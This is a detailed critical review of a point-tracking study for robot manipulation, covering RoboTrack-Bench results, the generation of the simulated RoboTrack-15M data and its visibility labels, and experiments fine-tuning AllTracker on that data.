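The leading trackers score closer together on RoboTrack-Bench than on RoboTAP. CoWTracker's lead over CoTracker3's online version shrinks from 4.7 points on RoboTAP to 2.1 on RoboTrack-Bench, and the stronger AllTracker version's lead shrinks from 2.7 to 0.8. Shao and colleagues conclude that older benchmarks exaggerate how much trackers differ. Resolution doesn't explain the smaller gaps, because sharper input should, if anything, have helped AllTracker and CoWTracker more on RoboTrack-Bench than on RoboTAP, whose videos have little detail to lose.

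The trackers rank in nearly the same order on RoboTAP and RoboTrack-Bench, though. The top two and bottom two are the same, and only CoTracker3's online version and the Kubric-only AllTracker, which are 0.4 points apart on RoboTrack-Bench, swap places. CoWTracker ranks first on both benchmarks, so a robotics team choosing a tracker by score would pick it either way.

RGB-Stacking is a worse guide to results on RoboTrack-Bench. TAPNext trails BootsTAPNext by 5.1 points on RoboTrack-Bench but beats it by 9.5 on RGB-Stacking. That lead is probably not a fluke of the re-test, because Jung and colleagues report a similar 66.2 for BootsTAPNext, and *Probing and Leveraging Video Diffusion Transformer Features for Robust Point Tracking* (Son, An and colleagues, 2025) lists TAPNext at 76.4.

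BootsTAPNext's trouble with long videos may be part of the reason. Jung and colleagues created TAPNext++ by training it further on synthetic videos, most of them much longer than 48 frames. The RGB-Stacking score rose from 66.2 to 73.4, closing most of the gap to TAPNext. But RGB-Stacking is a simulated benchmark, so more synthetic training might have helped regardless of video length. The RoboTAP score, however, fell from 62.6 to 61.1.

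BootsTAPNext has the highest DAVIS score of the eight models, but on RoboTrack-Bench it is 3.7 points behind CoWTracker and also trails AllTracker, which was trained only on Kubric. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that training on large amounts of real video doesn't necessarily help with manipulation, and suggest that web videos rarely show hands and objects at close range.

The comparison with AllTracker is a poor test of that idea because the two models differ in design, size and input resolution. Comparing BootsTAPNext with TAPNext is fairer. BootsTAPNext, the one trained on real clips, scores 5.1 points higher on RoboTrack-Bench, a larger gain than on any other benchmark. CoTracker3's gain of 0.4 fits the authors' view better. BootsTAPNext may look better on DAVIS simply because the clips there end before the tracker starts to drift.

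The re-test leaves out some strong recent trackers, including TAPNext++ and Track-On2. In the comparison by Son and colleagues, Track-On2 scores 67.0 on DAVIS and 68.1 on RoboTAP, while AllTracker scores 63.3 and 71.9. Neither omission seems likely to have changed the winner on robot videos, but an existing tracker that wasn't tested might score higher than 63.9, the best score in the re-test.

### Results by source

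| Tracker | DROID, Franka (167 clips) | YAM (24) | SO-100 (24) | EgoVerse, EVA (25) | EgoVerse, human (25) | Ego-Exo4D, human (42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTracker3 (offline, Kubric) | 60.0 | 68.3 | 58.1 | 61.8 | 58.3 | 54.7 |
| CoTracker3 (offline, + real) | 60.1 | 66.8 | 57.8 | 63.1 | 61.0 | 56.2 |
| CoTracker3 (online, + real) | 61.8 | 68.3 | 59.2 | 64.5 | 62.7 | 57.8 |
| TAPNext | 56.6 | 59.1 | 53.9 | 55.1 | 48.0 | 51.3 |
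| BootsTAPNext | 62.3 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 59.4 | 50.9 | 56.0 |
| AllTracker (Kubric) | 60.2 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 66.7 | 62.8 | 58.1 |
| AllTracker (+ mix) | 62.0 | 68.9 | 61.4 | 66.2 | 62.9 | 59.6 |
| CoWTracker | 64.4 | 69.2 | 63.2 | 66.4 | 60.9 | 59.2 |

All eight models score highest on the YAM clips and lowest on one of the two human sources, so Shao and colleagues call human manipulation the hardest setting. Six of the models score lowest on Ego-Exo4D. But on the human EgoVerse clips, both versions of AllTracker and the online version of CoTracker3 score slightly higher than they do on the benchmark as a whole, and only TAPNext and BootsTAPNext score very poorly.

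So hands may not be the main difficulty. Ego-Exo4D has the largest frames in the benchmark, and a small object can nearly disappear when a tracker shrinks such a frame to 256 by 256. Shao and colleagues list small objects among those that trackers still handle poorly.

Most of the sources have few clips, so small differences in score mean little, but some differences are too large to ignore. BootsTAPNext is slightly ahead of CoTracker3's online version on DROID but 11.9 points behind the version of AllTracker trained only on Kubric on the human EgoVerse clips. TAPNext is 14.8 points behind AllTracker on the same clips, which suggests a weakness in the design it shares with BootsTAPNext.

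The breakdown also helps explain the one swap in the rankings. The Kubric-only AllTracker beats CoTracker3's online version on five of the six sources, three of them by small margins, but loses by 1.6 points on DROID, the largest source. If all six sources counted equally, AllTracker would be about half a point ahead.

### Do the older benchmarks overstate readiness?

Shao and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks overstate how ready trackers are for manipulation outside the lab. They attribute the lower scores to RoboTrack-Bench's wider range of objects, places and robots. But only 2.2% of RoboTrack-Bench's points are static by the one-pixel threshold, compared with 20% of RoboTAP's. If static points are easy to track, trackers would score higher on RoboTAP even if its videos were otherwise just as difficult.

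Points that barely move are probably easy to track. A program that repeated the query position in every frame would place them within about a pixel, and CoTracker3 and CoWTracker both start from that guess and then correct it. Demler and colleagues found that all the trackers they tested followed stationary and background points "near-perfectly" and had much more trouble with fast ones.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose CoWTracker scored 95 on static points in both benchmarks, and treat its overall AJ as a weighted average of static and moving points. Its score m on the moving points then follows from the overall score:

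RoboTAP: 70.5 = 0.20 × 95 + 0.80 × m, so m ≈ 64.4

RoboTrack-Bench: 63.9 = 0.022 × 95 + 0.978 × m, so m ≈ 63.2

The gap between the benchmarks would shrink from 6.6 points to about 1.2. By the same calculation, the stronger AllTracker would score 61.9 on both benchmarks.

The figure of 95 is an assumption, because Shao and colleagues don't report separate scores for static and moving points. The result depends heavily on it. If static points scored 80, CoWTracker's gap would still be about 4.6 points. The calculation is also approximate because every video counts equally towards AJ, however many points it has, so static points concentrated in a few videos would affect the average differently from the same points spread evenly.

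With the looser threshold, 1% of the image diagonal, the shares are 35% and 6%. CoWTracker would then score about 57.3 on moving points in RoboTAP and 61.9 on those in RoboTrack-Bench, which would make RoboTAP the harder benchmark. But this threshold counts some points that move by several pixels as static, and a score of 95 is less believable for those.

Static points aren't easy for every tracker, however, since BootsTAPNext drifts on a still image. Kinetics is another reason not to judge a benchmark by its static points alone. Demler and colleagues class 88% of its tracks as static, yet all eight models do worst on it. But their definition is very loose. A point can move by 1.5% of the diagonal between frames, so it could cross the whole picture in 67 frames and still count as static.

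Static points can't explain the difference from RGB-Stacking either, where 37% of points are static by the one-pixel measure. If we again assume a score of 95 on static points, CoWTracker would score about 79.9 on the moving ones, still almost 17 points above RoboTrack-Bench. Some of the remaining gap may come from the labels, since human labels are less accurate than RGB-Stacking's exact ones.

Even so, a test of moving points may be more relevant to manipulation. If a fifth of RoboTAP's points are easy ones that the robot doesn't need, its average overstates how well trackers follow the objects being handled. The paper's conclusion about readiness would then still hold, but its explanation would be less certain, because choosing different points on the old videos might have lowered the scores almost as much as filming new robots in new places. Researchers could check this with fairly little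 work by removing the static points from RoboTAP's public annotations and scoring the same eight models again.

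## RoboTrack-15M, the simulated training data

RoboTrack-15M has 3,000 simulated videos of a robot arm picking up objects, with 5,000 tracks in each. Shao and colleagues wanted to test whether training on manipulation, which Kubric lacks, would help trackers follow it. The videos show 1,500 pick-ups, five in each of 300 simulated houses. Two cameras recorded each pick-up, one on the arm's wrist and one filming the arm and the objects from outside.

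### The simulator

The houses, objects and grasps come from MolmoSpaces, a simulation toolkit that Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) built mainly to test robot-control programs in far more places than anyone could set up physically. It has over 230,000 indoor scenes and 130,000 object models, which work with several physics simulators. RoboTrack-15M uses the MuJoCo simulator.

The 300 houses are from ProcTHOR, a 2022 program that generates floor plans and furnishes them by rule. MolmoSpaces has a basic set of 12,000 such houses, each with one to ten rooms. The average house contains about 72 objects, and a robot could pick up about 34 of them. To make the objects behave realistically, Kim and colleagues let every scene settle for about 20 simulated seconds, then removed objects that kept jittering or overlapped with others. They also pushed every loose object upwards to find any that were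 stuck inside something else.

MolmoSpaces also stores 42 million grasps for 48,000 objects. A program finds them by looking for pairs of opposite spots that a two-fingered gripper could squeeze. It then jolts the gripper and discards any grasp in which a loose object slips. A simple script can pick up an object by moving the gripper to a stored grasp, closing the fingers and lifting.

Shao and colleagues did not change the scene generation or the pick-up routine. In each episode, the program puts a Franka arm in a suitable place in the house, adds objects near it and has the arm pick one up. One version of the Franka in MolmoSpaces copies the DROID setup, including its cameras. If RoboTrack-15M uses that version, its robot and camera angles closely resemble those in the DROID clips, the largest group in the benchmark.

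RoboTrack-15M has one arm and one task, with no human hands. The simulator, MolmoSpaces, could supply much more variety. It has tasks such as opening drawers and putting objects into containers, and it includes a two-armed robot on wheels. According to Ai2, its code now also contains MolmoBot-Engine, a pipeline researchers can use to generate training data for their own robots and tasks. Shao and colleagues tried adding houses, but settled on 300 because more didn't help.

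The images are also fairly plain. Shao and colleagues rendered them with MuJoCo's older "Classic" renderer rather than the newer Filament. In a table comparing simulators, Kim and colleagues give MolmoSpaces only a bracketed tick for realistic rendering. However, they found a correlation of 0.96 between the success rates of robot-control programs in MolmoSpaces and on real robots. That is good evidence that the simulated tasks resemble real ones, but it doesn't show that the simulated and real images are similar for point tracking. Shao and colleagues list rendering among the possible reasons why their simulated data still falls short of real footage.

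### Why the tracks start from pixels

A 3D model is a mesh of flat polygons whose corners are called vertices. The most direct way to get tracks is to follow the vertices, because the simulator already has their positions. Zheng, Harley and colleagues (2023) did this in *PointOdyssey*, a dataset of animated people and animals.

Shao and colleagues rejected tracking mesh vertices for two reasons. First, vertices often lie on an object's edge, where a tiny shift can make the point appear to be on the background. A tracker trained on such points would see the background's appearance paired with the object's motion. Second, many MolmoSpaces objects have very simple meshes. A plain box may have only eight vertices, all at its corners, so no track could start in the middle of a side. Simple meshes are less of a problem in PointOdyssey, whose characters have detailed ones.

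Shao and colleagues start from pixels that show an object or the robot, so a point can come from any visible part of a surface. The TAP-Vid team did much the same with Kubric.

### The geometry

The calculation starts with a pixel (u, v) in one frame and its depth d, which is the distance from the camera to the surface, measured along the direction in which the camera points. The renderer produces a depth for every pixel. The camera's focal length f, in pixels, and the image centre (cx, cy) then give the spot's position relative to the camera:

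x = (u − cx) · d / f

y = (v − cy) · d / f

z = d

This step is called unprojection, because it reverses what a camera does when it flattens a scene into a picture. To get the spot's position in the house, the program applies the camera's rotation R_cam and adds the camera's position t_cam:

p_world = R_cam · (x, y, z) + t_cam

Next, it expresses the position relative to the rigid body on which the spot lies, such as a mug or one segment of the arm. It subtracts the body's position and undoes the body's rotation (the superscript T stands for the transpose, which reverses a rotation):

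p_local = R_bodyᵀ · (p_world − t_body)

A chip in a mug's rim keeps the same p_local however the mug moves, so the program has to calculate this only once. For any other frame t, it looks up where the body is and how it has turned, and puts the spot back into the house:

p_world,t = R_body,t · p_local + t_body,t

It then converts this to a position relative to the camera in frame t, which may have moved as well:

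p_cam,t = R_cam,tᵀ · (p_world,t − t_cam,t)

If the three parts of p_cam,t are x_t, y_t and z_t, the spot's position in the picture is

u_t = f · x_t / z_t + cx

v_t = f · y_t / z_t + cy

This gives a position even when something hides the spot. To set the visibility label, the program compares the spot's depth z_t with D_t(u_t, v_t), the depth of whatever surface the renderer drew at that pixel. It labels the spot visible if

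z_t − D_t(u_t, v_t) < 0.03 m

and hidden otherwise. A spot outside the picture also counts as not visible.

The same equations work backwards in time, so if the program picks a pixel in frame 60, it can calculate where that spot was in frame 1 and whether the camera could see it. This probably explains why 70% of the tracks have their query in the first frame, even though the program picks new pixels every 20 frames.

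### A worked example

Suppose the camera has a focal length of 400 pixels and an image centre of (320, 240), and that pixel (420, 240) shows a spot on a mug 0.8 m away. The pixel is 100 to the right of the centre, so

x = 100 × 0.8 / 400 = 0.2 m

and y is 0, because the pixel is level with the centre. The spot is 0.2 m to the right of the camera's line of sight.

The arm now moves the mug 0.1 m to the right without turning it or changing its distance from the camera. The spot is at x = 0.3 m, and

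u = 400 × 0.3 / 0.8 + 320 = 470

The track therefore moves from (420, 240) to (470, 240).

If the gripper passes 20 cm in front of the spot, the renderer draws the gripper at pixel (470, 240) with a depth of 0.6 m. The spot's depth is 0.8 m, and the difference of 0.2 m is well over the tolerance, so the program correctly labels the spot hidden. But if the gripper is only 2 cm in front, the rendered depth is 0.78 m. The difference of 0.02 m is within the tolerance, so the program labels the spot visible even though the gripper hides it.

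The depth test also has to detect when an object hides part of itself. Suppose the mug is 8 cm across, the spot faces the camera, and the mug makes a half turn in its original position. The spot is now on the far side, 0.88 m from the camera. The near side of the mug is almost 8 cm closer, so the label correctly changes to hidden. After the same turn, a spot on the blade of a butter knife would be only a millimetre or two behind the visible surface. The program would label it visible in every frame, whichever side of the blade faced the camera.

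### What the tolerance costs

Doersch and colleagues describe synthetic datasets as having "perfect tracks but imperfect realism". In RoboTrack-15M, the point positions are close to perfect, but the visibility labels aren't.

Some tolerance is necessary because a projected spot usually falls between pixel centres, so the depth at the nearest pixel belongs to a slightly different place on the surface. In the example above, one pixel covers 2 mm of a surface that faces the camera. On a side of a box that the camera sees at a steep angle, the depth can change by a centimetre or more from one pixel to the next. With a tolerance of 1 mm, the program would label many visible spots as hidden.

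Three centimetres is a loose tolerance at this range, though. The TAP-Vid team's tolerance for Kubric is about 1% of the distance, or 8 mm for an object 0.8 m away. The two tolerances are equal at 3 m, and wrist cameras are usually much closer than that to the objects they film.

The resulting errors are probably concentrated where a gripper holds an object, which is where they do the most harm. The gripper's fingers press against the surface, so a finger less than 3 cm thick can cover a point without changing its label. Some training labels may therefore mark points as visible when the gripper hides them. Shao and colleagues don't report how often this happens or why they chose 3 cm.

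Another dataset, *SynthVerse* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), avoids some of these errors by combining the depth test with a map of which object the renderer drew at each pixel. If a spot belongs to the mug but the pixel shows the gripper, the spot can't be visible, however close together the two are. This would correct the label in the example with the gripper 2 cm away, but not in the knife example, since both sides of the blade belong to the same object.

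### Choosing which points to track

Shao and colleagues first sampled points from the whole scene, including walls and floors. When they trained AllTracker further on a mixture of this data and Kubric, it did no better than with extra training on Kubric alone, apparently because most of the 15 million tracks followed the background.

To find out what was wrong, the team compared how far points move in the training videos and in RoboTrack-Bench. For each point, they measured the greatest distance from its first visible position over 56 frames, or about 3.7 seconds at 15 frames per second. They scaled the distances to a picture height of 256 pixels and made separate histograms for the exocentric and egocentric cameras in each dataset.

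They compared the histograms using the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If P and Q are the two histograms, each giving the share of points in every distance range, their average is M = (P + Q) / 2, and

JSD = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For each distance range, it multiplies the share in P by the logarithm of that share divided by the share in M, and then adds up the results:

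KL(P, M) = Σ P(i) · log(P(i) / M(i))

JSD is 0 when the histograms are identical. With logarithms to base 2, it reaches 1 when they don't overlap at all. (Shao and colleagues don't state which base they used. With natural logarithms the maximum is about 0.69, but the comparisons between datasets come out the same.)

A simplified case with two ranges, "still" and "moving", illustrates the scale of the JSD. Suppose half the points in one dataset are still and all the points in the other move. The average M has 25% still points and 75% moving ones. In base 2, the two KL values are 0.21 and 0.42, so the JSD is about 0.31. If only a tenth of the points in the first dataset were still, the JSD would be about 0.05.

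The first version of the training data had a JSD of 0.28 from the benchmark on exocentric videos, because most of its points lay on the static background. The team made two changes:

- They restricted the points to the robot and the objects it handles. This brought the egocentric videos into line with the benchmark.
- They moved the points on the robot's fixed base to the moving arm. This brought the exocentric videos into line too, with a JSD of 0.03.

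The fixed base mattered mainly for the exocentric videos, probably because a wrist camera seldom has the base in view. Of the versions the team tried, the final one gave the highest AJ on RoboTrack-Bench.

Kubric has a JSD of 0.05 on exocentric videos, so it is nearly as close to the benchmark there as the final robot data. On egocentric videos its JSD is 0.11. Shao and colleagues suggest that this is because Kubric's objects move in front of a static camera, while a robot's camera often moves with the robot. But the Kubric clips in common use have a moving camera, and elsewhere in the paper Shao and colleagues describe Kubric as objects falling "under camera motion". The higher egocentric JSD may instead be due to how far and how fast the camera moves. A wrist camera approaches an object until the object fills much of the picture, which makes points travel a long way.

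It is hard to tell how much of AllTracker's improvement came from matching the distances that points travel in the benchmark. Moving the training points off the background changed those distances, but it also put more points on grippers and handled objects, which may have helped however far the points travelled. A test could keep the points on the background but choose only those that move as far as the benchmark's points do. The wrist videos should have plenty of them.

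The team also used RoboTrack-Bench to guide these choices, so the benchmark is not a fully independent test of the trackers trained on the data. The effect is probably small, because they adjusted only a few broad settings and the final data also improved scores on other benchmarks that they hadn't tried to match.

### What the tracks follow

The final program samples points uniformly from all visible pixels of movable objects and robot parts. Larger objects therefore get more points, and the robot arm usually gets the most in exocentric frames because it is the largest thing in most of them.

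| | Exocentric camera | Wrist camera | All videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks on the robot | 82.1% | 69.6% | 75.8% |
| Tracks on objects | 17.9% | 30.4% | 24.2% |
| Query in the first frame | 61.8% | 77.6% | 69.7% |
| Static tracks (under 1 pixel of movement) | 16.7% | 12.6% | 14.7% |
| Not visible at least once | 13.5% | 16.5% | 15.0% |

An average exocentric video has about 4,100 tracks on the robot and 900 on objects. Many of these tracks carry nearly the same information. A Franka arm has seven joints, so the robot tracks follow the motion of perhaps a dozen rigid parts, including the gripper's. The dataset has 15 million tracks but only 1,500 separate pick-ups.

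Even the 900 object tracks may not all follow the object the robot lifts. Shao and colleagues call the sampled objects "manipulated" in one place and "movable" in another. If the program samples every movable object, an untouched bowl beside the target also gets points. The exocentric figures fit this reading, since the share of static tracks (16.7%) is almost as large as the share on objects (17.9%). Some static tracks could also be on the lowest parts of the arm, which turn only a little.

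By the same one-pixel threshold, 2.2% of the benchmark's points are static, compared with 14.7% in the training data. This is compatible with the low JSD because the histograms cover only 56 frames (3.7 seconds), so they don't include the motion of a point that the robot first moves ten seconds into a benchmark clip.

### Occlusion

The team matched the training data to the benchmark in how far points move, but not in how often they disappear. In the training data, 15% of tracks are out of sight at some point, compared with 57% in the benchmark.

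The training figure counts points that leave the picture as well as those hidden behind something, while the benchmark figure counts points "occluded at least once". This slight difference in definition can't explain the gap, because if the benchmark figure excludes points that leave the picture but are never hidden, using the same definition for both would widen the gap.

The 3 cm tolerance may explain a little of it, because the 15% leaves out any point that the program wrongly labels visible throughout. How the program picks points probably matters more. A point has to be visible at the moment of sampling, so one that is hidden for most of the video has few chances to enter the dataset. Most points are also on the arm, and little in a pick-up scene can get in front of it. The benchmark's annotators, by contrast, were told to look for interesting occlusions.

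RoboTrack-15M still has 2.25 million tracks with an occlusion (15% of 15 million), while the whole benchmark has about 1,400. But in a random training sample, about six tracks never disappear for every one that does. The team could probably change this ratio without rendering new video by sampling tracks with occlusions more often.

Longer or more complicated tasks might help as well. In a simple pick-up, the gripper closes on the object and lifts it, so a point under a finger may stay covered until the video ends. If the robot then put the object down and let go, the point would reappear, and the tracker could learn to find it again. MolmoSpaces already has such tasks. Shao and colleagues list reappearance after occlusion among the remaining weaknesses of their trained models.

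### PointOdyssey and SynthVerse

Other teams have also made synthetic data to go beyond Kubric, with different subjects.

Zheng and colleagues wanted PointOdyssey to have long videos and natural motion. Its 104 videos average about 2,000 frames, or more than a minute, whereas a Kubric clip has 24 frames. The videos feature 42 human and robot characters and seven kinds of animal. The human-shaped characters, including the robots, copy the recorded movements of real people, so the robots walk like people and don't resemble an arm on a table. In the outdoor scenes, the characters kick scattered objects out of the way. For the indoor scenes, the team rebuilt the rooms where the recordings were made, so a character sits where the real person had a chair.

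The camera paths in the outdoor scenes come from YouTube videos, and in some indoor videos the camera is on a character's head. Fog and smoke partly hide points, which doesn't happen in Kubric. Each video has about 18,700 tracks, for a total of roughly 1.9 million. That is far fewer than in RoboTrack-15M, but the tracks are very long and contain 49 billion labelled positions in all. Rendering took 2,600 GPU hours, or about 43 seconds per frame.

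SynthVerse is broader and includes robots. Zhao and colleagues assembled 48,000 sequences, with 5.8 million frames for training, covering animated films, indoor walkthroughs, people, 75 kinds of animal, and objects with hinges or soft parts. For the robot videos, they gave a simulated robot written instructions and filmed it with four cameras: one circling the scene, one overhead and two mounted on the robot's hands. They also recreated recordings of real hands handling objects, using 3D models of both. SynthVerse therefore includes human hands and a range of robot actions, which RoboTrack-15M lacks.

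| | PointOdyssey | SynthVerse | RoboTrack-15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos or sequences | 104 | 48,000 | 3,000 |
| Main subjects | People and animals | Many, including robots and hands | One robot arm picking up objects |
| Software | Blender | Blender and Isaac Sim | MuJoCo |
| Where points come from | Mesh vertices | Vertices or other surface points | Visible pixels |
| Visibility test | Depth | Depth and object maps | Depth, with a 3 cm tolerance |

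Zhao and colleagues tested SynthVerse by using it to further train TAPIP3D, a 3D point tracker. The tracker's score on the 3D version of AJ rose by 0.5 to 1.3 points on three sets of real videos. The videos show indoor scenes, street traffic and people in a studio, so the results are not direct evidence about robot manipulation. Shao and colleagues found that RoboTrack-15M was better training data than PointOdyssey, but they didn't train on SynthVerse. Comparing RoboTrack-15M with SynthVerse would be more interesting, because it could show whether a tracker for robots learns more from 1,500 pick-ups by one arm or from a mixture in which robots are one subject among many.

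## RoboTracker and the experiments on training data

Shao and colleagues mainly used AllTracker to test whether training on RoboTrack-15M makes trackers better. AllTracker has about 17 million parameters, roughly a sixtieth as many as CoWTracker, so it was practical to train it many times on different data. RoboTracker is the version they released.

### How AllTracker works

*AllTracker* (Harley, You and colleagues, 2025) treats point tracking as optical flow over long gaps in time. Ordinary flow connects one frame to the next, but AllTracker estimates the flow from the query frame directly to every other frame, for all pixels at once. If the flow to frame 9 is (40, −10) at pixel (200, 160), the point that started there has moved to (240, 150). Because every estimate refers back to the query frame, small errors don't accumulate as they do when a program chains flow from frame to frame.

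The model works through a video in windows of 16 frames, and each window starts eight frames after the previous one. Within a window, it goes through five steps:

1. A pre-trained image network called ConvNeXt-Tiny describes each frame on a coarse grid, with 256 numbers for every 8 by 8 pixels. A frame of 384 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 48 by 64 cells.
2. The model compares each cell of the query frame with every cell of the other frames by taking the dot product of their descriptions. This gives each query cell a heatmap for each frame, with a peak where the picture looks most like the original spot. The model keeps the heatmaps at five scales, the coarsest of which averages blocks of 16 by 16 cells.
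3. The first guess is that nothing has moved. Later windows start from the previous window's estimates for the eight shared frames and repeat the last of these for the eight new ones.
4. A network corrects the guess. For each query cell and frame, it takes in a 9 by 9 patch of the heatmap around the current estimate at each scale, the cell's description, and the current motion, visibility and confidence values. That makes 405 + 256 + 4 = 665 numbers. The network outputs corrections to the motion, visibility and confidence, and the model adds them on. It does this four times with the same network.
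5. A final layer expands the coarse grid to full resolution.

In the fourth step, convolutions spread information across the picture by combining each cell with its neighbours, so cells on a knife's handle can help to place the tip. Attention spreads information across time, between the 16 estimates for one query cell, so frames before and after a brief occlusion can help to place the point while it is hidden.

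The windows are only 16 frames long, or about half a second at 30 frames per second. If a gripper hides a point for two seconds, some windows contain no view of it, and the model has to carry an old estimate forward. The coarsest heatmap patch covers the whole picture, so the model can in principle find the point wherever it reappears. Harley and colleagues suggest that wider windows would resolve longer occlusions. RoboTracker has the same windows, because fine-tuning changed only the model's weights.

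AllTracker can also process live video. At 512 by 512 pixels, it handled about 58 frames per second, but its average position accuracy over nine benchmarks dropped from 66.1 to 62.6.

### How AllTracker learns

During training, the model is penalised for the distance between its estimate P_k after each correction round k and the true position P:

position loss = 0.05 × Σ 0.8^(4 − k) · w · |P_k − P|

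The sum runs over the four rounds, and |P_k − P| is the horizontal error plus the vertical error. The factor 0.8^(4 − k) is 1 for the last round and 0.51 for the first, so the final estimate counts most in the sum. The weight w is 1 for a visible point and 0.2 for a hidden one. The visibility label and the confidence value are trained with separate penalties. The target for the confidence value is whether the estimate is within 12 pixels of the truth.

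This limits the harm from RoboTrack-15M's loose visibility test. When a hidden point is labeled "visible", its position is still correct, so the position loss uses the right target but gives the point too much weight. The visibility output, however, learns from a wrong label.

Harley and colleagues trained AllTracker in two stages, first for 200,000 steps on Kubric, then for 400,000 steps on a mixture of ten optical flow datasets and several point-tracking datasets, including Kubric and PointOdyssey. The second stage raised average position accuracy on their nine benchmarks from 64.8 to 66.1. They released the weights from both stages, so Shao and colleagues could start from either.

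### The fine-tuning recipe

For most experiments, Shao and colleagues started from the Kubric weights and replaced the second stage with 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the same low value that AllTracker's second stage used. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. Half of each batch came from the dataset under test and half from Kubric, to stop the model from forgetting how to track in general.

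The control was trained for the same 10,000 steps, but only on Kubric. The table shows AJ for every version, and "mix" again means AllTracker's own second-stage data.

| Starting weights | Extra training | RoboTrack-Bench | RGB-Stacking | RoboTAP | Kinetics | DAVIS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kubric | None | 61.4 | 80.7 | 67.5 | 55.8 | 62.8 | 65.6 |
| Kubric | Kubric only (control) | 61.5 | 80.6 | 67.5 | 55.9 | 62.4 | 65.6 |
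| Kubric | Kubric + PointOdyssey | 61.2 | 76.4 | 64.7 | 54.4 | 63.0 | 64.0 |
| Kubric | Kubric + RoboTrack-15M | 63.0 | 83.6 | 68.2 | 56.5 | 63.6 | 67.0 |
| Kubric | Kubric + mix + RoboTrack-15M | 63.2 | 84.2 | 68.9 | 57.0 | 63.9 | 67.5 |
| Kubric + mix | None | 62.6 | 81.4 | 68.5 | 56.3 | 64.3 | 66.6 |
| Kubric + mix | Kubric + RoboTrack-15M (RoboTracker) | 63.4 | 83.2 | 68.4 | 56.6 | 64.6 | 67.3 |
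| Kubric + mix | Kubric + mix + RoboTrack-15M | 63.0 | 82.7 | 68.9 | 56.8 | 64.1 | 67.1 |

Compared with the control, RoboTrack-15M adds 3.0 points on RGB-Stacking, 1.5 on RoboTrack-Bench, 0.7 on RoboTAP, 0.6 on Kinetics and 1.2 on DAVIS. The control scores almost the same as the untouched weights, so these gains come from the new data and not from extra training. The exception is DAVIS, where the control lost 0.4 points, so the gain over the untouched weights is 0.8.

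The largest gain is on RGB-Stacking, which, like the training data, shows a simulated robot arm. The gain on RoboTAP, the older set of real robot videos, is less than a quarter as large. The gains on DAVIS and Kinetics are more surprising, since those two benchmarks show general scenes and the new data contains only one arm doing one task.

### Ten thousand steps against 400,000

The model trained with RoboTrack-15M scores slightly higher on average than AllTracker (67.0 against 66.6), although its second training stage was one-fortieth as long as AllTracker's. It scores higher on RoboTrack-Bench, RGB-Stacking and Kinetics, and lower on RoboTAP and DAVIS.

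This is a good result for 10,000 steps, but Shao and colleagues don't report a run of the same length on AllTracker's mix without the robot data. Models often make most of their improvement early in training, so a short run on the old mix might also have come close to the full 400,000-step run. The results show that a little robot data can replace the long second stage, but they don't show that the robot data is 40 times as efficient.

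On RoboTrack-Bench, the two models have almost the same position accuracy (75.8 for the short run and 75.7 for the long one), but the long run has a higher OA (86.9, compared with 85.3). A robot that needs to detect when its target goes out of sight might do better with the original AllTracker, despite its lower AJ.

Shao and colleagues call the old and new data complementary, which is partly right. Starting from 61.4 on RoboTrack-Bench, the long second stage adds 1.2 points and the short run with robot data adds 1.6. RoboTracker uses both, one after the other, and gains 2.0. If their benefits didn't overlap at all, the total gain would be closer to 2.8.

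### How much robot data to use

The team then varied the share of RoboTrack-15M in each batch from 0% to 100%. At 25%, average AJ on the three robotics benchmarks was 1.6 points above the control, and it levelled off after that. With robot data alone, the gain shrank to 1.0 points. Kubric therefore helps even on robot videos, perhaps because its objects tumble and collide in ways that objects don't when a robot picks them up carefully. The team chose 50%, which had the highest average over all five benchmarks.

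They also varied the number of simulated houses from 1 to 1,000, with five pick-ups per house. Each larger set included all the houses in the smaller ones.

| Houses | Pick-ups | Videos | Tracks | Robotics gain over control (AJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 100 | 500,000 | +1.7 |
| 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 5 million | +1.8 |
| 300 (RoboTrack-15M) | 1,500 | 3,000 | 15 million | +1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50 million | +1.6 |

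Training on the 500,000 tracks from ten houses, a thirtieth of the released dataset, gives nearly all of the gain. Adding the other 14.5 million tracks contributes about 0.1 points. A team that wants to make similar data for its own robot could probably start with a few dozen simulated pick-ups.

Shao and colleagues say that going beyond 300 houses has "a degrading effect". That reads a lot into a drop of 0.2 points. They give no spread from repeated runs, and two runs with the same data could easily differ by that much. (Even rounding matters at this scale, since the rounded scores for 300 houses give a gain of 1.7 instead of 1.8.)

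The plateau itself is easier to believe. Shao and colleagues suggest that it comes from every house having the same task, so new tasks and new robots would help more than new rooms. They haven't tested this. Another possibility is that 10,000 steps are too few to benefit from more data. Harley and colleagues used eight clips per step when they trained on Kubric. If Shao and colleagues did the same, each run used about 40,000 robot clips. That is about 400 clips from each video with ten houses (100 videos), but only four with 1,000 houses (10,000 videos). Four passes should still be enough to learn something from the extra houses, which favours the first explanation. A longer run with 1,000 houses would show which explanation is right.

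### Why did PointOdyssey do worse?

Mixing in PointOdyssey, the synthetic dataset of animated people and animals, lowered average AJ from 65.6 to 64.0. Shao and colleagues infer that the types of motion in the training data affect how well it transfers. But the two parts of AJ, position and visibility, changed very differently.

| Benchmark | Position, control | Position, PointOdyssey | Position, RoboTrack-15M | OA, control | OA, PointOdyssey | OA, RoboTrack-15M |
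|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTrack-Bench | 74.6 | 75.8 | 75.8 | 83.9 | 82.3 | 85.3 |
| RGB-Stacking | 89.7 | 89.8 | 91.2 | 92.1 | 87.2 | 93.5 |
| RoboTAP | 79.3 | 79.9 | 80.2 | 90.7 | 87.2 | 91.2 |
| Kinetics | 68.1 | 68.9 | 68.5 | 86.9 | 83.9 | 87.5 |
| DAVIS | 75.9 | 77.0 | 76.7 | 86.7 | 86.6 | 87.7 |

PointOdyssey improved position accuracy on all five benchmarks. It exactly matched the robot data on RoboTrack-Bench and did slightly better on Kinetics and DAVIS. It did worse on visibility, lowering OA by 3 to 5 points on three of the benchmarks.

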